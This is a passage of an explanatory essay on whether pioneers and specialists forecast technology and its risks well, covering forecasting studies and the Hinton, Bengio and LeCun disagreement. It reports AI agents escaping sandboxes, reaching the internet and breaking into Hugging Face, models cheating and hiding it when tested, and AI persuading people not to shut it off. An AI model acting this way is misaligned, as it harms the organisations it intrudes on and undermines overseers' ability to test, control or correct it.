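| Warned | Szilard on atomic bombs; the Franck group on an arms race | Frederick Soddy in 1903, who thought a suitable detonator might blow up the earth |
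| Dismissed | Robert Millikan in about 1930, who thought humans powerless to do "titanic physical damage" | Francis Aston in 1922, who thought the chance of detonating all the world's water too remote to take seriously |

Soddy and Aston both won Nobel Prizes for work on atoms, but few people retell their predictions. The two most popular examples of failed dismissals, by Rutherford and Wilbur Wright, are not in the table because they were about whether or when a machine would work, not how much harm it would do.

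Uneven memory can badly distort a track record. Imagine 1,000 judgements by pioneers, of which people remember half when serious harm follows and only one in 100 when it does not:

| | Judgements made | Judgements remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, harm came | 40 | 20 |
| Warned, no harm | 200 | 2 |
| Dismissed, harm came | 60 | 30 |
| Dismissed, no harm | 700 | 7 |

In the full record, harm follows 40 of 240 warnings, or 17 per cent, and 60 of 760 dismissals, or 8 per cent. Most warnings are false alarms, as in the earlier example of 200 products. Among the remembered cases, harm follows 91 per cent of warnings and 81 per cent of dismissals. A reader of popular history would therefore conclude that pioneers' warnings are usually right and their dismissals usually wrong. Someone who collected only stories of foolish panics would make the opposite mistake.

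A fair sample would start with people or documents chosen without regard to how their predictions turned out. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky had researchers grade the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, whom he picked because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. A similar study of pioneers would need statements written at the time, including those of people who saw no danger or changed their minds. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as serious harm and how long to wait for it. They would also have to record any precautions that followed a warning, because a warning that prevents harm would otherwise look like a false alarm.

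In 1933, the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's speech. Of the five whose answers Badash and colleagues report, Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford. The physicist H. H. Sheldon refused to believe that the discovery of fundamental principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence was unsure whether anyone would succeed but said his laboratory would keep trying. No one could have known from these answers who was right, but a newspaper reader could have seen that specialists disagreed.

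## Scored forecasts: specialists, generalists and simple rules

Famous predictions make a poor sample because people remember them for how they turned out. Researchers can avoid this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then grading all of them. Several studies have done this for specialists and for generalists, who have no expertise in the field. Some have also graded simple rules such as "predict no change".

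### Political forecasts and years of experience

The best-known of these studies is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to estimate the chances of future events, such as a change of leader. He collected more than 80,000 estimates, mostly covering the next one to five years.

In Tetlock's study, specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to beat people from other fields, or a rule that assumed leaders, policies and economic indicators would change as often as they had in the past. Kahneman and Klein blamed the task more than the experts. Critics have exaggerated how badly the experts did, and Tetlock has since pointed out that his study did not show that they forecast only as well as chimpanzees throwing darts.

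In Tetlock's study of expert forecasts, years of experience, a doctorate and access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy. Thinking style mattered more. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. Someone who has devoted a career to one technology may be tempted to think like a hedgehog, though Tetlock did not study engineers.

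These results are a reason not to treat seniority as a sign of accuracy, but years of experience are not the same as early exposure. A scholar who had studied the Soviet Union for 30 years by 1988 began more than 30 years after it was founded.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Tetlock asked forecasters to look 25 years ahead only in small side exercises, because few people expected them to show any skill at that range. Their answers could be graded starting in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and another 34 in 1997.

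The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock had left out countries with almost no chance of doing so, such as Iceland, because including them would have made everyone look skilled. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away.

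In 1988, forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons if they had spent a good part of their careers studying them, and four had. In 1997, they had to have written articles or other analyses on the topic, and 11 had. Nine of the 1997 forecasters counted as specialists on borders.

The researchers mainly used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 90 per cent and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

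| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule: give every case the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rule: predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The specialists did better than the generalists on weapons but not on borders. Both groups beat both rules, even though the average-rate rule used the true rate of change over the 25 years, which nobody could have known at the start.

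Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC) in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The curve shows how many real cases a decision-maker would catch, and how many false alarms they would get, by acting on forecasts above various thresholds. For example, someone who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30 per cent would have caught 82 per cent of the real cases and reacted to 4 per cent of the others.

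The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went on to declare nuclear weapons was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that did not, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 25 years the specialists' AUC was 0.97 and the generalists' was 0.89, so specialists would put about 3 per cent of these pairs of forecasts in the wrong order and generalists about 11 per cent.

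The specialists' AUC had barely fallen from its five-year level of 0.98, while the generalists' had fallen from 0.93. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25 years.

AUC measures only how well people rank cases. Someone who gave 2 per cent to every country that got the bomb and 1 per cent to every other country would have a perfect AUC, but anyone who relied on those numbers would have been unprepared. The specialists did better than that. Here are some of the average 25-year forecasts:

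| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear weapons by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger because that would make their field look more important. Both groups overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but specialists overestimated it less. When specialists put the chance of spread above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for generalists.

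### Why the specialists did better on weapons

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested "causal regularity" as the explanation. On this view, specialist knowledge helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders cannot easily see. Generalists also get the answer right when the causes are obvious, and nobody does when every case has different causes.

A country needs particular materials and skills to build a nuclear weapon, and its leaders must want one enough to accept sanctions or the risk of attack. A specialist can use much the same list of conditions for Pakistan as for Taiwan. But borders change in too many ways for one list to be much use, and a person who understands separatism in Canada may know little about Ethiopia.

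Etel Solingen, another political scientist, suggested that generalists had relied too much on the plausible theory that threatened countries with enough money and technology will build a bomb. This theory overlooks domestic politics and foreign pressure. The forecasts mostly fit her explanation. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists did to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, but slightly lower ones to Germany and Iran.

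This success is limited evidence that specialists forecast better. At most 15 specialists made the nuclear forecasts, and they largely agreed on which countries were dangerous, so their forecasts were not 15 independent tests. Only three countries crossed the line. Tetlock and colleagues accept that specialists will sometimes win by chance if they are compared with generalists enough times.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the result depended on how history turned out. When they counted Iran as having become a nuclear power, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, it shrank but did not disappear. The forecasters had spent only about a minute on each country, however, so people with more time might have done better.

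The study is evidence that current knowledge of a subject can improve long-range forecasts, at least when the subject has regular causes. It does not test whether seeing a technology's early years helps, because nuclear weapons were already 43 years old in 1988 and a person could become a specialist on them without having seen those years.

### A tournament on threats to humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included more questions about technology. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (generalists chosen for their strong record on short-range questions) made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, discussed their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the organisers reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and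 wrong*.

Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant near the bottom 3 per cent of the tournament.

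This near-equality hides a difference on AI. Four of the questions asked when AI systems would reach certain scores on tests, and the systems improved faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result that occurred:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
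| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the specialists were closer. They gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, their combined evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

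The specialists made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million.

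In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The earlier forecasts of wind and battery costs leaned towards pessimism, however, so specialists are not always optimistic.

### Simple rules and deep knowledge

Individual participants in the tournament, whether specialists or superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Even so, a pioneer who expects a trend to change should explain what will change it.

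Combining forecasts also helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

People can also extend trends too far. The programmer Dan Luu graded old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many were too vague or too distant to grade, and those he could grade did badly:

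| Predictor | Share Luu graded as correct | What the predictor relied on, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | 3% | Rapid progress in computers, biotechnology and quantum physics |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Exponential or faster growth |
| Patrick Dixon | 10% | Existing trends, with less exaggeration |
| Steve Yegge | 50% | Deep knowledge of software, and information from inside Amazon and Google |
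| Bryan Caplan | 100% | Cautious bets against other people's bold predictions |

Luu found nobody on the Wikipedia list with a good record, so for comparison he chose some successful predictors from memory, including Yegge and Caplan. He acknowledges that this could introduce many biases, so we cannot use the comparison to estimate how often deep knowledge leads to accurate predictions.

The percentages are also hard to compare because some predictions were much bolder than others. Caplan, an economist, got the highest score by making conservative predictions, which is closer to following a simple rule than to using inside knowledge. The scores depend on the grader too. A supporter of Kurzweil had counted 86 per cent of the predictions on one list as correct, while Luu counted 7 per cent of the same list.

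Luu's discussion of individual mistakes is more useful than his percentages. Kurzweil was himself a pioneer who built a machine in the 1970s that read printed text aloud. He later extended the curve of past growth in computer performance and predicted that growth would keep accelerating. According to Luu, semiconductor engineers at the time expected that smaller transistors would no longer bring the performance gains they had before. Understanding that mechanism would have produced a better forecast than extending the curve. But lecturers were already teaching it to undergraduates, so students who had missed the early decades of computing could know it too.

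Wide reading may be enough to forecast some questions well. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. An analysis in July had found that AI systems matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. These systems mainly read news and data and have no experience working in the industries and governments they forecast.

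### Forecasting AI since the tournament

Later surveys of AI forecasts suggest that people predict test scores better than effects on the world. For one survey, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The research group behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
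| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real programming problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks completed (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecaster also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology specialists in another study badly underestimated this kind of help. Evidently, a person can forecast a technology's test scores quite well and still misjudge what other people will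 be able to do with it.

About three-quarters of the forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. So forecasters did not need long experience to predict test scores well. The survey does not show whether people with more experience would have done better, particularly on the questions about money and danger.

AI company leaders are closer to the newest systems than almost anyone else. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI specialists also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

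The leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models and knew their companies' plans. Someone who left the field years ago would not have this advantage. The leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. Optimism happened to be nearly right in this period, but Herbert Simon's optimistic 1957 forecast of the next ten years of AI was badly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of superforecasters and specialists on AI, including economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people in industry. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the length of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median specialist predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster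 3.5. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result so far was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than specialists in 2022, but this panel's superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than its specialists did. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the specialists. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the specialists had. The tournament used different questions, so we can't measure how far the gap has closed, but generalists do seem able to catch up by following the news.

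### Do accurate forecasters agree about extinction?

It would be very useful if we could use people's records on short-range questions to decide whom to believe about long-range risks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the tournament's specialists were more worried about humanity's future than the superforecasters were, especially about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

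The organisers later compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their views on long-range risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant. Thirty-eight questions, several of them about the same trends, may be too few to separate skill from luck, and scores due to luck wouldn't correlate with anything. The questions were also mostly about progress and short-range events, whereas judging extinction risk means judging how people and institutions will respond to a technology over decades. Someone might forecast test scores well and know little about how those responses will go.

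Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when they don't expect anyone to check their forecasts soon. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but less extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues' explanation might also apply to confident optimists.

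Tetlock's 1997 forecasters faced the same problem when he asked them about nuclear war. Here are their average estimates of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Years after 1997 | Specialists on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No one had used such a weapon by 2022, so the specialists got better scores. But their 11 per cent risk implies an 89 per cent chance of 25 years without nuclear war, and the other group's 18 per cent implies an 82 per cent chance. The quiet period therefore favours the specialists' estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. If a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse than the others. Trusting the specialists more also makes little difference to a forecast for the next century, because the two groups' 50- and 100-year estimates are almost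 the same.

The tournament's next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. The result will be better evidence of which group understood AI's progress than of which group judged its risks correctly.

### Early builders among the forecasters

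A frequently cited study seemed to show that AI specialists know no more than anyone else about when human-level AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions from the 1950s onwards, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. They reported that both groups tended to expect human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern.

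Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for instance, a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said the error was found because he and Armstrong had published their data.

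Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions do differ, though the numbers are small. The people trying to build general AI expected it soonest, and their predictions looked more like the futurists' than like those of other AI researchers. The table cannot show who was right, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

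AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that one cause of such differences is that optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. People who work on a technology early may be selected in the same way. Suppose 1,000 engineers consider joining a new field, and 200 of them think it will succeed within 20 years. If half of these optimists join but only 5 per cent of the other 800 do, the field starts with 100 optimists and 40 others. More than 70 per cent of the early builders are then optimists, compared with 20 per cent of all the engineers, before any of them has learned anything from the work.

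Luu's essay has a more flattering anecdote about early builders. He thought Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders had been uncannily good at predicting which technologies would matter, though their dates were too vague to grade. He credits their deep knowledge and the information that flowed into the company. But he picked them from memory, and they could help make their predictions come true by deciding what Microsoft would build.

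These studies compare specialists with generalists, or people who have had long careers with those who have had short ones, and none isolates the effect of early exposure. A veteran who has stayed in a field has both early experience and current knowledge, so even if veterans were more accurate, we would not know which was responsible.

A better test would ask the same questions, on the same day, of people who joined a field in its first years and equally well-informed people who joined later. It should also include people who joined early but have since left, because they have the early experience without the current knowledge. Some questions should cover accidents, misuse or other harm, since people who forecast progress well may not forecast harm well. Researchers who already run expert panels could start by asking each member when they first worked on the technology.

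## Weighing pioneers who disagree: the founders of deep learning on AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. LeCun spent a year in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio worked with LeCun at Bell Labs a few years later. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could kill everyone, while LeCun is not worried. All three saw the early stage of deep learning, so a listener cannot decide which of them to believe from early exposure alone.

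### What each of them said in late 2026

In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he replied that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that assuming 1 per cent would be very foolish. But he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

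Hinton worries mainly because people have never before made anything more intelligent than themselves. He thinks an AI system could do enormous damage without a body, by manipulating people, designing viruses or attacking computer networks. In an earlier interview, reported in The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*, he said people could not count on switching such a system off, because it might persuade them not to. He wants researchers to work out how to build systems that do not want to harm us.

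Hinton has given much the same figure for several different events. TechSpot, Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* and NDTV Profit reported on three of his other interviews:

| Interview | What might happen | When | Hinton's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, 2025 | AI takes control from humans | Eventually | 10–20% |
| BBC, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | About 10% |
| The Guardian, autumn 2026 | AI causes human extinction | In the coming decades | 10–20% |
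| NDTV, autumn 2026 | AI causes catastrophic harm | Not stated | 10–20% |

Hinton gives the same range for catastrophe and extinction, although a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction and so ought to be more likely. He told NDTV that his figure was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, objected that a number is not scientific just because a scientist says it. His objection to the number is fair, but his own estimate of a zero per cent chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 has no better basis.

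Hinton told The Guardian that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes his point that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. A listener should therefore take "10 to 20 per cent" to mean "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore", and not try to work out whether he means 12 or 18.

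Hinton's view of when a catastrophe might come has changed more than his estimate of its probability. He told *Newsnight* that he used to think it might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over 40 years, the risk in the first ten would be 2.5 per cent. Someone who moves from that view to a 10 per cent risk over the next ten years has become about four times as worried about the near future, even though the overall figure is the same.

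In an interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier" but had concentrated on the good side of his work. He worries that people or AI systems with bad goals will have more and more intelligence at their service, though he gave no percentage for the risk. He also thinks that the usual way of training AI teaches it to cheat and hide the cheating. He compares this to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn to slow down only near the detectors, and very clever drivers might hack the detectors.

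LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, not to extinction as the headline suggests. He blames those incidents on bad engineering. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he is more worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. He also argues that making language models larger will not produce human-level AI, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an article on Developpez.com.

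### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around its controls, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three founders all knew about the incident but drew different lessons from it.

Hinton told NDTV that the incident was a stark warning, because agents could now break into accounts and communicate through a message board that nobody had meant them to use. Bengio said that it made him expect serious danger sooner. LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked, and escaped because the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable.

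LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and he and Bengio could agree about why the agents behaved as they did. An agent rewarded for completing a task may break in somewhere because that helps to complete it. But a preventable accident can still be likely. The Challenger accident was preventable, and NASA launched anyway. To conclude that the behaviour isn't worrying because it is preventable, LeCun must also believe that companies will build good enough sandboxes, including for systems much more capable than today's. That is a judgement about companies, competition and regulators as much as about computers, and the three founders won the Turing Award for their work on computers.

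Bengio's drivers are a partial answer to LeCun. If an AI system can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. LeCun could reply that a well-built sandbox works even if the system inside is dishonest, as a locked door works on a dishonest person. Their disagreement is then about whether engineers can keep building sandboxes that the next system cannot escape, a question that nobody's work in the 1980s answered.

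### Early exposure and present access

Hinton became worried because of what a later AI model could do, not because of anything he saw in the early years. He told Lazarus, a journalist at The Spectator, that he was shocked when PaLM, Google's large language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that it might be a much better form of intelligence than ours. Google announced PaLM in 2022, about 50 years after Hinton started working on neural networks, and his early exposure had not led him to expect such an ability. In 2025 he said that ten years earlier he had not believed AI would get this far, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*.

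Hinton worked for Google in 2022, so he had direct experience of the newest systems. A person can have this without having seen the field's early stage. Jacob Coxon, for example, is 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private.

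Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) do what people intend.

Long experience may still have helped Hinton notice that PaLM was unusual. Someone who had spent decades watching language programs fail would know how strange it was for one to explain a joke. But he left Google in 2023 and has since learned about new models mostly as other outsiders do. The examples he gave NDTV in 2026 came from incidents companies had already made public.

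LeCun thinks working close to the newest systems can distort people's judgement. He told Forlini that some staff at AI companies suffer from "paranoia", which he blames on effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned about AI. Whether or not he is right about the cause, people who already fear AI may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a company's staff are not a random sample of people who have seen its models.

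People who work with current AI models also haven't seen the later systems whose risks they are judging, though the gap is smaller than for people who saw only the early stage. Hubinger considers the extinction risk from today's chatbots low and worries about future systems that improve themselves. He can observe how fast models are improving and how they misbehave now, but he has to infer what a superintelligent one would do. Anyone weighing his testimony can ask how the models he has seen differ from the ones he fears, just as Collins asked Barish about the prototype gravitational-wave detector.

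### Are unworried researchers uninformed?

The founders may disagree partly because unworried researchers have not looked into the arguments. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking AI researchers and engineers how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with statements about risk. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics.

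Of these respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

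People who knew the ideas were more worried:

| Statement | Agreement among people familiar with a related idea | Agreement among others |
|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 15% | 41% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 29% | 41% |

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. The figures fit just as well if worry comes first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The small group of safety researchers in the sample could also produce part of the pattern. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and they probably chose that work because they were worried. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57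 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5 per cent of the differences in the other. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, and that argument would be about as good as the argument that scepticism comes from ignorance of ideas like instrumental convergence.

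An experiment within the survey could have helped distinguish between the explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short articles, three warning about dangerous technology and one ordinary news story about AI. If ignorance kept people calm, the warnings should have made them more worried, but opinions hardly changed. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per article, and a few minutes' reading doesn't give someone real knowledge of a field.

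LeCun knows the argument for instrumental convergence and rejects it, so ignorance is a bad explanation of his view. In 2019 he publicly debated the argument with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and Bengio joined in.

Larger surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers think. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. As Field notes, about 40 per cent of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent. Hinton's figure is higher than the typical researcher's, but many researchers share it.

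Those estimates are also rough. When the researchers asked other respondents about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, twice as high as for the first question, even though the first outcome includes the second. AI researchers seem to be giving gut feelings too, so even an average of thousands of their answers is not a measurement of the risk.

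Neither survey shows whether people who entered the field early are more worried. Field's academics had a median of about five years' professional experience, so few of them can have worked on neural networks when they were unfashionable. The nearest thing to evidence about seniority is a remark by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression of one company, whose founders were worried about AI from the start. Senior staff there may be more worried because they joined earlier, see more confidential work, or were promoted for sharing the company's outlook.

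### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. whether other experts agree
3. what other experts think of them, including their qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

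Laypeople often cannot check an expert's technical claims, but Goldman thought they could still notice whether one side keeps answering objections while the other does not. LeCun's point about sandboxes and Bengio's about drivers are arguments that the other side could answer. LeCun's description of Anthropic's chief executive as "deluded" is not an argument about AI, and neither is Hinton's remark that Huang wants to sell more chips, although Hinton's remark matters for the fourth kind of evidence. Goldman also warned that quick, smooth replies may show only skill at debating.

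The agreement of other experts helps less than it seems to. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no support for the guru's opinion. LeCun in effect makes this charge when he says that many people in AI safety share an agenda. The charge has some force against a count of safety researchers, but much less against the survey by Grace and colleagues, because most people who publish at AI conferences do not work on safety.

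Prizes don't help us decide which founder is best qualified to judge AI risk, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all won the Turing Award and Hinton's Nobel Prize was also for technical work. Bengio has the most relevant qualification because he chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by many specialists. Preparing it involves reading about harm as well as algorithms, so it covers more of what matters to AI risk than designing neural networks does.

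All three have interests:

- Hinton sold his company to Google for $44 million in the early years of the deep-learning boom, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. He no longer has an employer to please, though his warnings do bring him a great deal of attention.
- Bengio helps to run LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI. Donors are more likely to support it if they think that ordinary AI is dangerous.
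- LeCun founded AMI Labs, a company working on "world models", which learn about the physical world instead of language. It would benefit if investors decided that language models were a dead end, and strict regulation could hurt it.

These interests make each man's opinion a little less informative, but they don't show that any of them is insincere. LeCun, for example, dismissed the danger for years before he founded AMI Labs.

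### What their records show

The founders share their greatest success as forecasters. When Hinton began his career, most AI researchers thought that neural networks were nonsense, as he recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). He, Bengio and LeCun kept working on them and were right. This record is a good reason to listen to all three about what neural networks can learn, but not to favor one of them over the others. They are also famous because their unpopular bet succeeded, and researchers who made unpopular bets and lost did not get the same recognition.

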